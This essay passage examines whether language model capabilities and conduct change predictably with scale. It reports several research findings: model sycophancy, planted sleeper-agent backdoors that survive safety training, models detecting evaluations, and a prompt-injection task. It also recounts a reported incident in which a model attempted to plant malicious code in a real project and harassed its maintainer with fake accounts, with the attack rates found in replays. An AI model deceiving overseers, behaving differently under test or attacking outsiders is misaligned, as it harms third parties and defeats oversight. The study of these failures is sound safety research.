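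A different approach is to forecast the best score that anyone will reach with a given amount of computing power. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this upper limit for six benchmarks, using about 7,000 versions of models released since 2022. They fitted the limits to older models and checked them against newer ones. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models within the limit differed from the expected share by less than 2%. In mathematical reasoning, the limit kept rising as newer models outperformed older ones that had used the same computing power. Developers had found better methods, which cannot be predicted from a curve based only on size or computing power.

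### Claude Mythos Preview and the trend in hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because it considered the model's hacking skills dangerous. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined whether those skills broke from the existing trend. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, which mostly measures how well models exploit known software weaknesses. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

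Seven months is a lot for a trend little more than a year old. The UK's AI Security Institute had similar trouble with its own trend. As The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster estimate.

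The evidence on finding new weaknesses is less clear. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 organizations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws given as much effort. In curl, a heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

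None of this tests the maxim directly, because Epoch AI plotted ability against release date instead of size. A version of Mythos Preview saved partway through development scored close to GPT-5.5, and the version released in April was much stronger, so further training evidently accounted for a good part of its lead over GPT-5.5. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, gives size a larger role. He sees no break in the trend after accounting for the model's size and the time that had passed, and thinks the real break was that developers could make models larger again. If he is right, someone could have predicted the jump from the model's size, but not from its release date alone.

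### Predictions that nothing could refute

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two claims that enthusiasts for scaling often treat as one. The weak claim is that loss keeps falling along a power law as computing power grows. A larger model whose loss stopped falling would refute it. The strong claim is that new abilities will appear unexpectedly as the loss falls. This claim is not refuted if a larger model shows nothing new, because a believer can always say that the ability will appear at the next size or that nobody has tested for it yet. The same objection applies to people who fear scaling, since Hendrycks and Woodside expect new qualities in larger systems but do not specify which qualities or at what size.

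One successful prediction is enough to refute the narrower claim that nobody can predict a particular ability from small models. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want researchers to name the abilities they expect and register their predictions before training, using several metrics. OpenAI registered its HumanEval predictions before GPT-4 finished training. Wei and colleagues suggested that the tasks on which the largest models of 2022 still did no better than chance, including chess and difficult mathematics, were the most likely to emerge next, but they did not give the model size at which any of them would.

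## Whether a model's conduct changes as it is scaled

A developer who could forecast every ability of a larger model would still not know how the model would use them. Safety depends on whether a small model that follows instructions, gives truthful answers and resists misuse will still do so at a hundred times the size. The best evidence comes from comparing models of different sizes within a family, a set of models that one developer trained in roughly the same way. Differences between families may be due to the data or the training method rather than size.

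### Trends that reversed

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. The contest offered up to $100,000 for an important task with this pattern. The organizers received 99 entries and ran them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Entrants had no access to some of these models, so they could not tailor a task to the quirks of every model family. Eleven entries won third prizes, and none met the standard for a first or second prize.

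People find most of the winning tasks easy. One asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a misspelling such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones corrected it more often, probably because they had learned normal sentences more firmly. The task most relevant to safety was Prompt Injection, in which the model has to ignore any instructions in the text it is given. An assistant that reads email needs this skill, since a stranger could put instructions in a message. Models got better at the task with size up to a point and then got worse.

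Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters on the 11 tasks. The largest was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the original contest. As model size increased, scores fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and fell throughout on the other four, including Prompt Injection. Adding a single worked example to the prompt stopped the steady decline on those four.

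A possible explanation is that each task contains an easier one that misleads some models. Suppose there are two possible answers. A model that can do neither task guesses and is right half the time. A somewhat better model follows the familiar pattern but misses the instruction to break it, so it is nearly always wrong. A still better model follows the instruction. Someone who had seen only the first two would expect the third to do even worse. But the recovery was often incomplete, and on several tasks the 540-billion-parameter model did no better than the smallest one. Because there were only four model sizes, the evidence for a recovery also comes from only one or two models.

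Larger models still do worse than smaller ones on some ordinary test questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports this for 3.9% to 11.3% of questions, depending on the benchmark, and finds the same pattern within the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. Some of these differences would occur by chance, and a wrong answer to a science question is a failure of ability more than of conduct.

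### Flattery, falsehood and hidden behaviour

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is closer to what people mean by bad conduct. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short biography of a user, followed by a question on which the user probably had an opinion. Larger models agreed with the user more often. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, agreed more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and language research. Models that had only learned to predict text showed a similar pattern, so later training on human ratings was not the only cause. A small model may seem more independent because it cannot work out from a biography what the user believes.

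*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which larger models showed more social bias and repeated more falsehoods. The evidence on falsehoods came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. But Wei and colleagues note that TruthfulQA scores also turned upward in still larger models, and Amin found a similar turn in base models. A warning based on the initial decline in scores would have been wrong about those larger models.

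The effect of size on a model's conduct can depend on its training, so it makes little sense to ask about that effect without specifying the training. Also in 2022, Deep Ganguli and others at Anthropic hired people to provoke harmful answers from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Models trained on human ratings became harder to provoke as they grew, while plain models, without that training, were about equally easy to provoke at all three sizes.

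Researchers at FAR AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety, found that larger models tended to be slightly better at resisting attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. The improvement was not reliable, and training against attacks was a much more efficient defence than making the model larger. In separate work, FAR AI found that larger models learned harmful behaviour more readily from a small amount of bad training data. A larger model also learns faster from good examples, so whether its faster learning helps depends on what developers train it on and whether someone has slipped in bad examples.

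*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, best supports the pessimistic reading of the maxim. The researchers trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. For example, a model would write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert weaknesses if it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, and the hidden behaviour persisted most in the largest models. This suggests that a method for removing bad behaviour could work in tests on a small model and fail on a large one. It doesn't show that larger models become deceptive by themselves, because the researchers had planted the behaviour.

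### Awareness of being tested

All these studies observe models in tests, and a model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. Researchers have therefore asked whether larger models are better at recognizing tests.

Researchers usually use a linear probe to measure how well a model distinguishes tests from real use. They run the model on pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other real use, and record the numbers it computes internally. The average difference between the two sets of numbers gives a direction. They then check how well this direction separates new prompts. A score of 0.5 means the probe does no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates the prompts perfectly.

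In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary and colleagues applied this method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They concluded that evaluation awareness rises with size along a power law, so developers could forecast it. However, they included more than two sizes from only one model family, Gemma 3. They also excluded the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, partly because they suspected that Qwen's developers had trained on test questions.

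Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, added Qwen back to the analysis. Across six sizes of Qwen 2.5, the score rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion, and was 0.73 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.66 at 9 billion and 0.59 at 27 billion. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorized the test. With only 200 prompts of each kind, chance could move a score by about 0.05 in either direction. The decline in Gemma 2 is too large to be chance, but the smaller changes in Qwen may be noise.

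A simple power law doesn't fit these families, but the decline in Gemma 2 may not be caused by size. Google trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions to imitate a larger model and the 27-billion-parameter version directly on text, so the versions differ in training method as well as size.

The probe also shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. The smallest Llama model had the highest score, 0.87, but performed at about chance when Manek asked it directly whether a prompt came from a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the internal distinction in all six open-weight models it examined, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, so the distinction is not confined to the largest systems.

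The layer where Manek's probe worked best changed more strikingly with scale. It was near the end of the network in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and near the start in the 14-billion-parameter one. The best layer also moved earlier in Gemma 2 at its largest size, but not in the two Llama models. If a developer built a safety detector for the best layer of a small model and installed it at the same relative depth in a large one, it could miss the signal.

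### Whether larger models fail more coherently

Two models can make equally many mistakes in very different ways. One might give the same wrong answer every time, as a system with the wrong goal might, while the other gives a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

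Bias is the part of the error that repeats across attempts, and variance is the part that doesn't. The paper defines incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if all the error is bias and 1 if all of it is variance.

Researchers had Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters answer each question at least thirty times, and sorted the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer mistakes. On easy questions, the mistakes that remained were more coherent in larger models. On the hardest questions they were no more coherent and perhaps less, though this trend was noisy. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

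A model's incoherence can rise even as the model becomes less erratic overall. Suppose a larger model cuts total error from 40 to 10, with variance falling from 20 to 8. Incoherence rises from 50% to 80% because the consistent part of the error has fallen even further, from 20 to 2. Hägele and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curve. Larger networks learned which point to aim for faster than they learned to move towards it consistently.

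They expect that when advanced AI fails on hard tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. This counts against the idea that scaling turns a well-behaved model into a capable schemer. But most of their tests had a known right answer, and the training objective was roughly in line with it. They acknowledge that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve.

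### Adding agents

The organizations in Gall's book grew by adding people and departments. The nearest equivalent in AI is a team of agents, which are language models that use tools and act in repeated steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The table compares the teams' average scores with those of single agents.

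| Task | Change from a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read regulatory filings while another reads the news. Crafting an object takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and finished. A team assigned separate agents to the recipe, the inventory and the crafting, and spent much of its budget on messages between them. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

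Errors spread most when the agents worked independently and nobody checked their results before combining them. Kim and colleagues estimate that such teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinating agent checked the work. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused, which the researchers inferred from logs, not the number of failed tasks. The teams failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

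The maxim fits these results fairly well, because a team often behaves differently from one of its members. But the difference was partly predictable. A formula based on measured properties of the tasks and teams explained only 37% of the variation in scores, yet it picked the best arrangement for 87% of the cases that the researchers had held back. Each team also had roughly the same total budget as the single agent, so the comparison tested dividing up work more than expanding a system.

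*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents on web development tasks. Each agent had the least text to process in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. Both papers measure success or resource use, and neither shows whether agents that each follow their instructions will also do so as a team, which is the question closest to Gall's worry about organizations.

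### Successive models are not plain expansions

Most people see scaling through a succession of increasingly capable commercial models, which are poor evidence for the maxim because developers also change the data, the training method and the safeguards, and usually do not publish the models' sizes. Worse behavior in a new model may come from its size or from any of these changes, while better behavior may mean that the developer fixed a problem that size alone would have made worse. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the difference is due to size.

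An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard it is to separate the causes of a model's conduct. In July 2026, the Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access enabled and some safeguards disabled. The model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

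The Institute then replayed the incident in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the model just before the attack and edited its summary of earlier work to indicate that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked every time, although, when asked separately, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. It attacked in 3 of 25 runs even after the researchers added a section telling it not to. This failure was highly consistent, unlike the accidents that Hägele and colleagues expect. Opus 5.5, a newer Claude model, did not attack in the replay.

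The researchers also built 100 new simulated scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Among Anthropic's models, the rate was 8% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for the more capable Mythos 5. It fell to 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, all released after Mythos 5. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The results for the later Claude models suggest that conduct gets better as models improve, although the results for OpenAI's models, or for the first two of Anthropic's, might suggest the opposite if taken alone.

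Greater ability may explain part of the rise. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, their written reasoning mainly cited a practical obstacle. The newer Claude models more often cited the attack being harmful or outside the task. If the weaker models refrained only because they could not carry out the attack, their better record is weak evidence of how a more capable version would behave. Järviniemi and colleagues add that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so the model might act differently in a real setting.

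The improvement in Claude is similarly hard to interpret. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, but the newer Claude models' reasoning did so much more often. The newer models may have behaved better because they recognized the test, so the Institute could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. To explain the whole fall in the attack rate from 60% to 1%, test awareness would have to have prevented 59 of every 60 attacks. That would be a very large effect, but it is hard to rule out because a model can recognize a test without writing so in its reasoning.

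Anthropic's own audits also barely estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, or in which direction, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In the company's figures, which cheema collects, this awareness appeared to influence something the model did in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

Researchers can strengthen or weaken the internal signal of test awareness in some open-weight models. Anthropic could try the same on its newer models and rerun the 100 scenarios. This would help show how much of the models' restraint depends on recognizing a test. To isolate the effect of size, a developer would have to train models of several sizes on the same data with the same method and run the same scenarios on each.
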